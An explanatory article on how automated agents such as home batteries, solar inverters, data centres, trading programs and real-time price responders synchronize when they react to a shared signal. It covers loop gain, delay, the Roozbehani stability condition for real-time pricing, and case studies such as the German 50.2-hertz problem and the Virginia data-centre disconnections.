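# Synchronization and herding when many automated agents react to one shared signal

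## Shared signals, automated agents and feedback loops

Many devices and computer programs now buy, sell, charge or switch off without a person deciding each time. When many of these automated agents act on a shared signal, such as a price, a forecast or a clock time, they often act at the same moment. Synchronization means agents acting at the same time or in the same phase, whatever the cause.

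Home batteries are a simple case. The owner sets the battery to charge from the grid when the electricity price falls below a certain level. If thousands of households use similar settings and pay the same hourly price, their batteries start charging together in the first cheap hour of the night. Kyllmann (2026), in *Germany could curb power price swings, reduce renewable subsidies with batteries*, reported that Germany already has more than 21 gigawatts of battery storage, most of it in homes, although many home batteries do not yet react to market signals. Some fleets have a coordinator, a system that steers many agents by broadcasting a signal or by sending each its own instruction. Parkinson (2026), in *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*, described one such fleet operating during a heatwave.

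The batteries' effect on the grid depends on whether they also move the price. Hirth (2026), in *The overlooked price feedback*, simulated 100 German households behind one transformer, half of them with a battery that charges at up to 4 kilowatts. Without batteries, the neighbourhood's demand peaks at 169 kilowatts, on a February evening. Fifty batteries charging at once add 200 kilowatts. Hirth first used wholesale prices that did not respond to charging. The batteries charged together in the cheapest hours, usually on winter nights, and peak load (the average over the busiest 1% of hours) rose 83%. Hirth then copied the neighbourhood 190,000 times to represent the whole country and let the wholesale price rise with demand. Charging in the cheapest hour now raised the price in that hour, so the batteries spread their charging over the night. Peak load was 6% lower than without batteries,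 and the hours in which the whole local fleet operated in perfect synchrony fell from 169 a year to 7.

The fixed-price run is an open loop because the signal drives the agents but their actions do not affect it. Responsive prices create a feedback loop, in which the agents' actions change the signal they act on next. A loop can also be open because the agents do not respond to the signal. MIT News' *The too-smart-for-its-own-good grid* describes the traditional electricity system as open in this way, since the wholesale price follows demand but customers see only an averaged bill and do not respond to the price. Smart meters and automated devices close the loop by making demand respond to the price.

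A feedback loop can also be closed nationally but open locally, because one neighbourhood cannot move a national price. When Hirth put batteries in a single neighbourhood, the result was the same as under a fixed price. A companion paper, *An analytical model to explain under which conditions home batteries create new load peaks* (2026), gives the algebra. Under a fixed price, the new peak is the ordinary load in the cheapest hour plus the full charging power of every local battery. Under a responsive price, the national fleet fills the nightly trough in demand (net of wind and solar power) until the price is flat, and each neighbourhood does its share of the charging. Any part of the price that does not respond, such as a network charge fixed in advance, can cause the batteries to charge in the same hour again.

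Hirth's reassuring result comes from computing the equilibrium directly, assuming that electricity retailers predict their customers' charging correctly and that households then charge as predicted. In practice, retailers announce prices before anyone charges. If one hour is slightly cheaper, identical batteries all charge in that hour. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive, and the batteries move out again. The feedback that spreads charging out can therefore make the whole fleet switch back and forth between hours when it works through prices fixed in advance.

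### Gain and delay

A shower with a long pipe has the same fault. The bather feels cold water and turns the tap towards hot. Nothing happens for some seconds, because the water in the pipe left the tap earlier, so the bather keeps turning. When the hot water arrives there is too much of it, and the mistake repeats in the other direction. A control-theory paper, *A Convex Solution of the H∞-Optimal Controller Synthesis Problem for Multi-Delay Systems* (2018), puts this into one line:

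dT/dt = −α (T(t − τ) − w)

Here T is the water temperature at the tap, w the temperature the bather wants, τ the travel time in the pipe and α how quickly the bather turns the tap. The paper notes that the temperature is often unstable even for one bather if the delay is significant. In an equation of this form, the swings die away when α times τ is below π/2, about 1.57, and grow when it is above, so the longer the pipe, the more slowly the bather must turn the tap for the temperature to settle.

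Loop gain is the size of the change that returns after one trip round a feedback loop, divided by the size of the change that started it. Suppose a price is 10 euros above its resting level, buyers cut back, and the next price is 8 euros below that level. The gain is 0.8. The next prices are 6.4 euros too high and then 5.1 too low, so the swings fade. With a gain of 1.2, the deviations would be 10, 12, 14.4 and 17.3 euros, and they would keep growing until something else stopped them. For electricity, the gain depends on how strongly demand reacts to price compared with supply. The delay also matters, because buyers are responding to a price that is one interval old. If the price moved while they acted, they could stop as soon as the gap closed.

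Adding agents usually raises the gain of a feedback loop, even when each agent reacts no more strongly than before. *Taking a shower in Youth Hostels* (Matzke and Challet, 2008) analyses bathers who share a limited supply of hot water, so that each bather's adjustment disturbs the others. If everyone wants a temperature halfway between cold and hot, and all turn their taps by the same small amount, the effect on temperature grows with their number. By the paper's formula, 20 bathers get five times the change that one bather would get from the same turn.

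### What a power grid needs

Supply and demand on a power grid must match almost exactly at every moment. The grid's frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when consumption exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds consumption. Grid operators correct the difference with reserves, which are power plants and batteries paid to raise or lower output on instruction. Prices change only at intervals. US wholesale prices change about every five minutes, and Germany's main wholesale market used hourly prices until September 2025. The physical balance can shift considerably between price changes.

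Belgium and the Netherlands use a shared signal to help balance the grid. Every minute the Dutch grid operator, TenneT, updates *Balance delta*, a table showing how much balancing power it is calling on and at what price. Firms may depart from their schedules in response, and TenneT pays them if their departure, measured over a 15-minute settlement period, helped the system. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing on Power System Stability* (Lips and Lens, 2025) reduces the problem to two firms. A power plant fails and leaves the grid 200 megawatts short, and each firm has 150 megawatts ready. If one firm responds, the shortage shrinks to 50 megawatts, but if both do, it becomes a surplus of 100. Counting only the firms' response, the loop gain is 0.75 with one firm and 1.5 with two. Because each firm switches in its full 150 megawatts whatever the size of the fault,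 a smaller fault leads to a larger overshoot, and with a 100-megawatt shortage the two firms' gain is 3.

Each firm in this game profits only if the other stays out, and neither knows what the other will do. When both randomize using the equilibrium probabilities from game theory, up to half of the rounds end in an overreaction.

*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates the same mechanism using Belgian market data for 2023. The simulated batteries discharge at full power above one price and charge at full power below another, and they receive the price about two minutes late. The first 200 megawatts of batteries cut the cost of balancing the grid by around 12.5%. Beyond that the cost climbs, and from 450 megawatts it is higher than with no such batteries. The problem would not correct itself, because the batteries still make money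 at 450 megawatts and their owners have no reason to stop. The swings also largely cancel out within 15 minutes, so they barely show up in the settlement accounts.

The simulated batteries ignore their own effect on the price. Real traders may account for theirs, but Dutch experience suggests they do not always do so well enough to avoid large swings. In March 2025 Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch grid operators, showed the regulator data from a morning when the national balance swung by 1 gigawatt while four large grid users switched rapidly on and off. It argued that weather was an unlikely cause because the four switched so closely together, and wrote that such swings were large enough to affect the frequency of the European grid. Average swings within the quarter-hour had grown from about 40 megawatts in late 2023 to about 60 in the summer of 2024. The Belgian operator Elia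 (2025) now lists discouraging such oscillations among the aims of its pricing formula.

TenneT's first remedy, in December 2024, was to lengthen the delay before publication from two minutes to five. As in the shower example, a longer delay makes any given response more destabilizing. But it also makes the information less valuable, and TenneT hoped that fewer firms would respond to it, which would lower the gain. Lips and Lens were unsure whether the oscillations would shrink.

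### What a financial market needs

On most stock and futures exchanges, the shared signal comes from an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the book holds offers to buy 500 shares at $10.00, 300 at $9.99 and 200 at $9.90. Someone who sells 1,000 shares at once uses up all three, and the last trade is at $9.90. If the book had held offers to buy 5,000 shares at $10.00, the price would not have moved. Liquidity is the ease with which people can trade an asset without moving its price much, and it depends on how many offers are in the book at that moment.

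Many of those offers come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell the same asset and earn the small difference between the two prices. A market maker's program can cancel its offers in a fraction of a second if price movements threaten losses. The next sale then moves the price further than the last one did. A falling price can therefore raise the loop gain, which is part of what happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

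Markets differ from grids in that each sale needs a buyer, a point Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) make in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*. A selling herd is therefore always only part of the market, though talk of "everyone selling" tends to hide this.

### Three routes to the same crowd

Agents can act alike at the same time because they respond in the same way to a common input, copy one another, or adjust to one another until they synchronize. The cause matters because hiding the agents' actions from each other would stop copying but would not stop them from responding alike to a common input.

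A common input is enough to synchronize the batteries, even if they have no information about one another. Investors who sell shares after a rise in interest rates are also responding to a common input rather than imitating one another, so Bikhchandani and Sharma call their behaviour "spurious" herding. Herding in the wider sense includes agents choosing the same action either because they copy one another or because they reason alike from the same information.

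The standard account of copying is the information cascade, a state in which an agent's best action no longer depends on what it privately knows. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the idea in 1992. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with people who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right more often than not, and each sees what earlier people did but not their hints. Ann follows her hint. Bob follows his if it agrees with Ann's choice, and tosses a coin if it does not. If both adopt, Carol should adopt even when her own hint is against it, because two choices in favour outweigh one hint. The next person therefore learns nothing from her choice, so everyone after her faces the same decision and also adopts.

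Everyone in the story is rational, yet the crowd is still often wrong. If each hint is right 55% of the time, the cascade settles on the wrong answer 43.4% of the time, hardly better than the 45% error rate of a person deciding alone. In Banerjee's version, people choose a point on a line and are rewarded only for an exact hit, and the crowd can again settle on a wrong choice. A little public information can break a cascade, though. The basic model assumes that latecomers pay the same price as Ann did. On a stock exchange, early buying raises the price, so Bikhchandani and Sharma consider the model a poor description of share trading.

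Mutual adjustment can synchronize agents without an outside event or a leader. If several metronomes are started at random times on a board that can roll sideways, they eventually tick together, because each swing pushes the board a little and the board pushes the other metronomes. Physicists call such systems coupled oscillators. A price can link agents in the same way when every agent's trade shifts it slightly and every agent responds to the shift.

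These routes look similar from the outside. According to a 2015 note from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, earlier empirical studies labelled clusters of similar trades as herding, although a common reaction to public announcements could have produced the same clusters. Experiments and simulations can distinguish the routes more easily because the experimenter controls what each agent sees.

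Swings in electricity demand under real-time pricing come mainly from a common input, and a feedback loop then amplifies them. Rebound peaks after demand response also come mainly from a common input, because the operator simultaneously releases all the devices it has held back. The flash crash came mostly from mutual adjustment, as programs reacted to one another's trades through the price. Trading algorithms built on similar models, a monoculture, respond alike to the same news, while algorithms that learn from trading against each other also adjust to one another. Language-model agents can respond to a common input when they share a message, adjust to one another when they see each other's choices, and form a feedback loop when they draw on the same resource.

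*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) distinguishes the effect of a fault in a model shared by financial AI agents from the effect of the agents' responses to one another. In the paper's mathematics, adding more agents built on the same model does not reduce the risk from the shared fault. If agents also defer to their peers, the harm multiplies, and if they defer more under stress, they can fail together even without a shared fault. The parameters are illustrative, so the paper shows how the two effects combine but does not establish how large they are.

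## How a common input makes many small choices coincide

A single household's electricity use jumps when someone turns on an oven, but a city's changes smoothly because the jumps come at different moments and mostly cancel out. When many devices respond to the same signal, their jumps can coincide, even if the devices have no effect on the signal. The resulting correlation between any two devices can be too weak to notice, yet across a whole city it can account for most of the variation in total use.

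Take N devices, each of which is on with probability p. The pairwise correlation r measures how strongly two devices tend to be on together. It is 0 if they switch independently and 1 if they are always in the same state. The variance of the number of devices that are on is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

and its square root is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically strays from its average. Np(1 − p) is the variance for independent devices. The bracket adds the effect of the pairs: each device has N − 1 partners, and each partner contributes r times the variance of a single device.

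Suppose 10,000 water heaters draw 2 kilowatts each and are on 10% of the time. On average, 1,000 are on and draw a total of 2 megawatts. If they switch independently, the standard deviation is 30 heaters, or 60 kilowatts. If the correlation between each pair is 0.1, the standard deviation is 949 heaters, or about 1.9 megawatts, which is nearly as large as the average. Even a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance. Adding more independent heaters makes the total steadier relative to its average, but with a correlation of 0.1 the standard deviation stays at about 95% of the average however many heaters are added.

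The formula does not give the peak load. In one hypothetical case, a signal alternates so that each heater is on with a probability of 19.5% in half of all hours and 0.5% in the other half, and the load moves between about 3.9 and 0.1 megawatts. In another, each heater is on independently with a probability of 9%, except in about 96 hours a year, when a signal turns them all on and they draw 20 megawatts. The average, the correlation and the standard deviation are the same in both cases, but a cable built for 5 megawatts could carry the load only in the first.

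### Batteries that follow one price

In *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022) simulated the distribution of load for households with batteries. Each household uses 0.5 kilowatts on average, and its use varies randomly and independently of the others'. Every hour, a controller that uses no forecasts compares the current price with a limit that depends on how full the battery is. In the paper's example, the limit is 40 cents per kilowatt-hour for an empty battery and falls steadily to 20 cents for a full one. If the price is below the limit, the household runs on the grid and charges its battery at the full rate, for instance 2 kilowatts. Otherwise it runs on the battery and buys only what the battery cannot supply.

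The price is a random series that keeps returning to its mean. Its mean and spread come from German short-term trading between 2014 and 2020. The price does not respond to demand, so this is an open loop.

With a 40-kilowatt-hour battery and the best choice of limits, a household's average cost falls to less than a quarter of its original level, but the total load on the grid varies much more. Without batteries, the load follows a narrow bell curve, and in the simulations it never reached twice its average. With batteries, the distribution peaks at both extremes, at zero when every household is running on its battery and at the maximum when all of them are charging. With 2-kilowatt charging, that maximum is 2.5 kilowatts per household, or five times the average.

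A long period of high prices removes the differences that households' habits create between their batteries, because a 10-kilowatt-hour battery that supplies half a kilowatt is empty after about 20 hours. By then every household has the same high price limit for charging, and they all start charging in the first hour that the price drops below it. In the paper's example that limit is close to the average price, so the peak can come at quite an ordinary price. Many of the batteries may already be full when the price reaches its lowest point some hours later. Han and colleagues point out that demand can therefore peak while generation is still scarce.

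Extreme peaks appear abruptly once the batteries exceed a certain size. As the batteries grow beyond that size, the peaks become rarer but higher, because households do their buying in fewer hours. Peaks are also less likely when the price changes slowly, but only because the batteries run out during long periods of high prices and households have to buy anyway.

Synchronization arises easily in the model because all the households have the same battery and the same limits, and their charging never raises the price. Hirth's simulations suggest that a price that responds to demand could spread the charging out, although such prices can also destabilize demand. Outside the model, technical standards and manufacturers' defaults often produce identical settings too.

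### Germany's 50.2-hertz threshold

German grid rules introduced in 2005 and 2006 gave hundreds of thousands of solar installations the same switch-off point. They required generators on the low-voltage network to disconnect immediately if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz, as Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, explains. Solar power was negligible at the time. For any one plant, switching off is a sensible response to a surplus of power.

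By 2011 solar power was no longer negligible. *Grid-related ancillary services*, published by the German economy ministry (BMWi), cites an Ecofys study which found that around 9 gigawatts could shut down at once on a sunny day. That is the output of 9 to 13 large power stations, and the reserves of the whole European grid could replace only 3 gigawatts. Frequency is practically the same across the continental grid, so all the inverters (the devices that convert a solar panel's current for the grid) would have reached their shutdown threshold together, and a surplus of power could have become a much larger shortage within moments.

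The remedy was slow because most of the inverters had no remote connection. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) counted about 315,000 systems that needed new settings, most of which required a technician's visit, and put the cost at 65 to 175 million euros. It proposed that some inverters reduce their output gradually as frequency rises and that others switch off at different frequencies depending on their type. An ordinance of July 2012 gave grid operators three years to do the work. By August 2014 they had converted 200,000 installations, after delays in coordinating network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt. Gradual reduction has been mandatory for new solar inverters across Europe since 2018, Clean Energy Wire reports.

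Different thresholds work here because each plant that switches off lowers the frequency, which makes the next one less likely to have to switch off. The ministry described a similar problem at 49.5 hertz, where wind, biomass and other plants with a capacity of 27 gigawatts would have shut down automatically. Electricity is already short at that frequency, and each shutdown lowers the frequency further towards the next plant's threshold. Spreading out the thresholds would only have slowed the collapse, so these plants needed settings that kept them running.

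### Frequency swings at the change of the hour

At six in the morning on 24 January 2019, the continental grid's frequency reached 50.173 hertz, not far below the old solar threshold. The sun had not risen, so German solar panels were producing nothing. The electricity market's timetable caused the rise. Engineers call such swings deterministic frequency deviations because they recur at predictable times.

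Demand changes continuously, but generators sell electricity in blocks of fixed length. Suppose demand rises steadily from 50 gigawatts at six o'clock to 54 at seven. Generators sell the average, 52 gigawatts, for the whole hour and step up to that level at six. This creates a surplus of 2 gigawatts, and frequency rises. By seven there is a shortage of 2 gigawatts, and the next step up creates another surplus. In the evening, when demand is falling, generators step down and frequency dips. Fifteen-minute blocks would cut the largest mismatch in this example to half a gigawatt.

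The payment rules make the steps sharper. A firm has to deliver the right amount of energy over the whole block, and the best way to do that is to change output at the last moment and as fast as its plants allow. In its *Report on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2019), ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributed about 85% of the deviations larger than 75 millihertz over two years to such predictable causes. A deviation of that size uses up more than a third of the grid's 3 gigawatts of fast reserves.

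On 10 January 2019 the evening dip coincided with a faulty measurement that was already holding frequency about 30 millihertz too low. At 21:02 frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, its lowest since 2006, and an automatic scheme in France cut 1,250 megawatts of industrial demand within five seconds.

Europe's main day-ahead electricity market moved from hourly to quarter-hourly blocks on 1 October 2025. Böttcher, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations in the European Power Grid*, compared the next three months with the same months of 2024. Grid frequency was at least 75 millihertz above 50 hertz for 0.61 hours, down from 2.23, and at least that far below for 1.70 hours, down from 3.49. One season is limited evidence, since frequency had improved by a similar amount between 2017 and 2018. But a gradual trend is an unlikely explanation,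 because the combined time above and below was still almost 8 hours in the three months just before the reform.

The reform made the coordinated steps smaller and more frequent. Quarter-hourly swings grew, and many conventional power plants still sell in blocks that begin and end on the hour, partly to avoid the cost of starting up for short runs. The dip at 22:00 also remained. In January 2019, it had already accounted for 14 of the 20 fastest falls in ENTSO-E's list. Böttcher and colleagues think a likely reason is that German noise limits become stricter at that hour, so wind turbines slow down or stop together for reasons unrelated to electricity trading. Tariffs that change at set times can also synchronize demand, for example when car chargers all start as a cheap rate begins.

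### Data centres and a dip in voltage

At about seven in the evening on 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The line's automatic controls tried three times from each end to restore the connection. The original failure and these attempts caused six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid's protection worked as designed, but about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of data centres at 60.

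The January 2025 *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traced most of the loss to a counting rule. When the voltage dips, a data centre switches to batteries and normally returns to the grid soon afterwards. Many centres also count the dips, and after three within a minute they move to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. This is prudent for a single site, since repeated dips may mean that the supply is about to fail. But these sites were all near the same line, so they counted the same dips. When the third came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

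The sudden surplus raised both frequency and voltage. Neither reached a dangerous level, though operators had to switch off equipment that supports the voltage. NERC was concerned about what would happen as data centres grew, because grid planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for a loss of demand on this scale.

A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reports that a fault on another line led data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. In all, PJM's load fell by about 3,800 megawatts. In 2024 the data centres had mostly responded to the same outside event, but by 2026 there were enough of them that some disconnections triggered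 others.

Regulation has been slower than the growth in demand. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. These will not specify which voltage dips a data centre must stay connected through. PJM does not expect such requirements until 2027 and is considering rules of its own. It took a similar approach to wind and solar inverters that disconnected too readily, approving voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

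Shared settings and schedules also contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, although they were far from the only cause. Many Spanish wind and solar plants helped hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that affects voltage but delivers no net energy. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. So when large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts shortly after 12:32, they also absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose. Investigators identified schedule changes that drove fast swings in output as one of the weaknesses, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

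ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives no single root cause. Conventional power stations did less than they should have to control the voltage, and operators had to manually connect some of the equipment that lowers it, which took too long. Plants then began to disconnect because the voltage was too high. Their thresholds differed, and some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. As with the German plants at 49.5 hertz, these differences offered little protection. Each disconnection removed some of the reactive power absorption that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose towards the thresholds of the remaining plants, and three large groups of plants disconnected within about 20 seconds.

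## When real-time electricity prices destabilize demand

Real-time pricing charges electricity users a price that changes with the wholesale market every few minutes or every hour. Many economists favour it because users then buy less when electricity is scarce and more when it is plentiful. This steadies the grid only if users respond by roughly the right amount. An operator that announces prices in advance does not know how users will respond, and if they respond strongly enough, each new price can be further than the last from the one that would balance supply and demand.

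In *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2012) worked out when real-time prices can destabilize demand. In their model, a system operator matches generators with users. The operator knows what the generators charge, but not how much the users value electricity.

### From one price to the next

At the start of each interval, for instance every five minutes, the operator forecasts demand. In the simplest case it assumes that users will consume as much as they did in the last interval. It orders that much generation and sets the price at the marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit at that level of output. Users see the price and decide how much to consume, and their consumption becomes the operator's next forecast. In symbols:

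λ(t + 1) = c′(d(λ(t)))

Here λ(t) is the price in interval t, d(λ) is users' total consumption at price λ, and c′(x) is the marginal cost of producing an amount x. The last price determines demand, and that demand determines the next price. A high price reduces consumption, which lowers marginal cost, so a price that is too high leads to one that is too low. Economists call a similar pattern in other markets a cobweb. Farmers, for example, decide how much to plant before they know the price their crop will sell for, so a year of high prices can lead to a glut.

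The arithmetic is easiest with straight lines:

price = a + b × demand

demand = D − e × price

The price rises by b dollars per megawatt-hour for each extra gigawatt of demand, and users cut their demand by e gigawatts for each extra dollar. The constants a and D set the starting levels. An error in the price causes an error in demand of −e times that size, which causes an error in the next price of −b × e times the original. The loop gain is therefore b × e, and the minus sign means the price error changes sign at every step.

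Suppose b is $10 per megawatt-hour for each gigawatt, e is 0.05, a is $10 and D is 8 gigawatts. The market is in equilibrium at a price of $60, when users consume 5 gigawatts. If the operator starts too high, at $70, users consume only 4.5 gigawatts and the next price is $55. The following prices are $62.50 and $58.75, which get closer to $60 each time. If users respond more strongly, with e at 0.12, and D is 12.2 gigawatts, the equilibrium is still $60 and 5 gigawatts. But a price of $70 now cuts demand to 3.8 gigawatts. The next prices are $48, $74.40 and $42.72, and the swings grow until they reach a limit that the linear model omits, such as demand falling to zero.

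The gain depends on the generators as much as on the users. Once the cheap power plants are all running, each extra gigawatt comes from a much more expensive one, and b can be several times higher. If b rises from 10 to 30, the gain for the calmer users in this example (e = 0.05) rises from 0.5 to 1.5. The same appliances with the same settings could therefore be harmless at night and destabilizing on an evening when supplies are tight.

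### The elasticity condition

Real supply and demand curves are not straight, so the gain varies with price. Roozbehani and colleagues therefore use price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity demanded or supplied for a one percent change in price. In the calmer example, a 1% rise from the resting price cuts demand by 0.6% and would bring 1.2% more supply onto the market. The ratio of these figures is 0.5, the same as the gain. For the more responsive users, the ratio is 1.44 divided by 1.2, or 1.2. At the resting price, the ratio of the two elasticities always equals the loop gain.

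The maximal relative price elasticity, θ, is the largest value that this ratio reaches at any price. If θ is below one, the price settles from any starting point. Random disturbances keep a real market from ever settling completely, but θ also limits how restless it can be. Roozbehani and colleagues measure volatility as the average change in the logarithm of supply from one interval to the next, which for small changes is close to the average percentage change. They prove that it cannot exceed

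C/(1 − θ)

where C depends only on the size of the disturbances. The ceiling is 2C when θ is 0.5, 10C when it is 0.9 and 100C when it is 0.99. Actual volatility may be well below the ceiling. A similar formula limits the volatility of the price, but it replaces θ with a different ratio, based on how quickly marginal cost and the users' marginal value change with quantity.

A θ above one does not prove that the market is unstable, because θ is a worst case over all prices, including prices at which the market never stays for long. In the calmer example, the ratio would be 2.75 at a price of $120, yet a market that started there would still settle at $60. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) wrote in their preprint that the system eventually becomes unstable when the ratio exceeds one, but the published version claims only that the method can then no longer put a meaningful limit on volatility.

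The article deals with this by generalizing elasticity. Ordinary elasticity is the slope of the supply or demand curve multiplied by price over quantity. The general version first raises price over quantity to a power l. The market is stable if the largest ratio is below one for at least one value of l. For straight lines, l = 0 works well because it leaves only the slopes to compare, so the ratio is b times e at every price.

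The article's own example has a production cost of x² and users who consume a fixed amount u whatever the price, plus an amount that depends on the price. Its table gives the largest ratio for three values of u:

| Fixed demand u | l = 1 (ordinary elasticity) | l = 1.5 | l = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1.299 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.872 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.595 | 0.459 |

The markets with u at 0.3 and 0.5 are stable because other values of l give a ratio below one. With u at 0.25 the market is on the boundary, and for smaller values the price did not settle in simulations. Ordinary elasticity makes all three markets look equally dangerous, but its ratio approaches 2 only when the price is close to zero. In this example the fixed demand keeps every price after the first at or above 2u, so with u at 0.5 the price stays at 1 or more, where the ordinary ratio is never above 0.67.

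### Simulated volatility and the share of responsive users

Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated a day in a market with an average demand of about 4 gigawatts and a new price every five minutes. They compared its volatility with that of a similar market whose users did not respond to the price. In one simulation, they kept only 7.5% of the usual fixed demand and made the rest depend on price, while production costs rose with the cube of output. The price was 51.12 times as volatile as without real-time pricing, and they called the system "practically unstable". In another, they kept 70% of the fixed demand and let costs rise with the square of output. Demand was 2.33 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. They chose the cost and demand curves for illustration, so the ratios are not predictions for any particular grid.

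In further simulations, volatility rose as the amount of fixed demand shrank. Real-time prices have little effect on volatility if only a small part of the population pays them. In the linear example, if only a quarter of the more responsive users see the current price, e falls from 0.12 to 0.03 and the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.3. A pilot scheme with a few thousand homes could therefore run smoothly for years without showing whether the same tariff would be safe for everyone. The effect depends on how much demand responds to the price, regardless of whether that demand belongs to independent households or a single coordinator.

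The model leaves out congested power lines and limits on generating capacity. Roozbehani and colleagues cite simulations in which congestion made little difference to the general behaviour, at least when users and generators were fairly similar.

### Delay and the length of the interval

A price signal also takes time to reach users. Nutaro and Protopopescu (2009), in *The impact of market clearing time and price signal delay*, added this delay and a clearing time, the interval between price calculations, to an earlier model of the electricity market. They found an upper limit on both, beyond which the market becomes unstable. They also found that when the clearing time is fairly long, delaying the signal can make the market more stable, and speeding it up can destabilize it.

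The linear example can produce the same effect. Suppose the operator sets a price every five minutes, but it reaches users two minutes late, so they spend the first two minutes of each interval responding to the previous price. The operator bases its forecast on average demand over the whole interval. Without the delay, a gain of 1.2 made the swings grow. With the delay, the price is first $10 too high, then $7.20 too low, $0.40 too high, $3.20 too high and $2.50 too low, and the swings die away. When one price is too high and the next too low, the responses to them partly cancel out in the average. The swings still grow if the delay is shorter than about 25 seconds, because too little cancels out, or longer than about 4 minutes 10 seconds, because users then spend nearly the whole interval responding to an outdated price.

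Faster communication therefore doesn't guarantee stability, and neither do less frequent price updates. Roozbehani suggested to MIT News that utilities could update users' prices every hour or so, rather than every five minutes, to shield them from some of the market's volatility. There would be fewer swings in a day, but in the linear example each error would still grow by the same factor from one price to the next, and slow devices would have more time to respond.

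### Devices that can wait

Demand at a given price also depends on recent prices. A dishwasher that has just finished will not run again just because electricity gets cheaper, while one that has been full since yesterday may start at an ordinary price. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated a million users of this kind. Each user has a price limit and buys one unit of electricity when the market price is at or below it. The limit then drops to a random lower level. While the user waits to buy again, the limit has a chance of rising in each interval, typically one in a thousand.

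In the main simulation, the price varied randomly around an average of 1, and an average of 979 users bought in each interval. In the busiest intervals, more than a hundred times as many bought, or about a tenth of all users. The price fell below 0.5 in only 0.14% of intervals, but those intervals accounted for 16% of all purchases. The strategy saved users money, as they paid an average of 0.65. The results were similar with other kinds of price series, including one based on a century of the Dow Jones share index.

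The peaks look extreme partly because the model leaves out demand that cannot wait, which would make the total much steadier in a real grid. The price also does not respond to demand, so the peaks arise from a common input, as they did with the batteries that Han and colleagues simulated. The model still suggests that an operator would have trouble using the price to control demand. Average demand grew exponentially as the price fell, and at the same price it could differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on whether an even lower price had recently drawn in most of the willing buyers. Krause and colleagues doubt that such a market could reach an equilibrium price.

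### Forecasts and bids

The operator in the basic model makes a very crude forecast, and a better one would help. If it instead uses the average demand of the last two intervals, with a gain of 1.2, an error of $10 is followed by errors of −$6, −$2.40, $5.00 and −$1.60, for the same reason that a moderate delay stabilized the market. Roozbehani and colleagues tested forecasts that combine demand from several past intervals and found that they could stabilize a market that started near its resting price, as long as θ was no more than about 3. But once θ exceeded 1.05, no forecast of this kind stabilized the market from every starting point. A market that stays stable after everyday disturbances might still start to swing after a large one, such as the loss of a power plant.

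Past demand is a poor guide if users are about to respond to a new price. An operator that knew D and e in the linear example could calculate the resting price of $60 directly and announce it. In practice, D and e change constantly, as do the charge in users' batteries and the number of tasks they have postponed.

Day-ahead prices create a further problem because users see them after utilities have forecast demand, but before deciding when to use electricity. In *Implementing Flexible Demand*, Kühnlenz, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) simulated such a market, with demand modelled on Finland's. Utilities forecast their customers' consumption from past days and buy that amount for each hour of the next day. The market then publishes hourly prices, and flexible users move their daily peak to the cheapest time. The hours that utilities expected to be busiest are the most expensive, so flexible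 users avoid them. The grid operator then has to pay some plants to reduce output in those hours and others to increase it when the shifted demand arrives.

A small number of flexible users lowered total costs in this simulation, but beyond a certain share of flexible users, the balancing costs rose steeply and outweighed the savings. Because everyone shared the balancing costs, flexible users always paid less than inflexible ones, so each household still had a reason to become flexible. Bruninx and colleagues found a similar conflict with their simulated Belgian batteries.

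Kühnlenz and colleagues argue that utilities could not solve this by anticipating the shift, because the corrected forecast would produce new prices and users would respond to those too. Their argument depends on the assumption that users shift their whole usage pattern for even a tiny saving. If some users needed a larger saving than others, there might be prices at which just the right number shifted.

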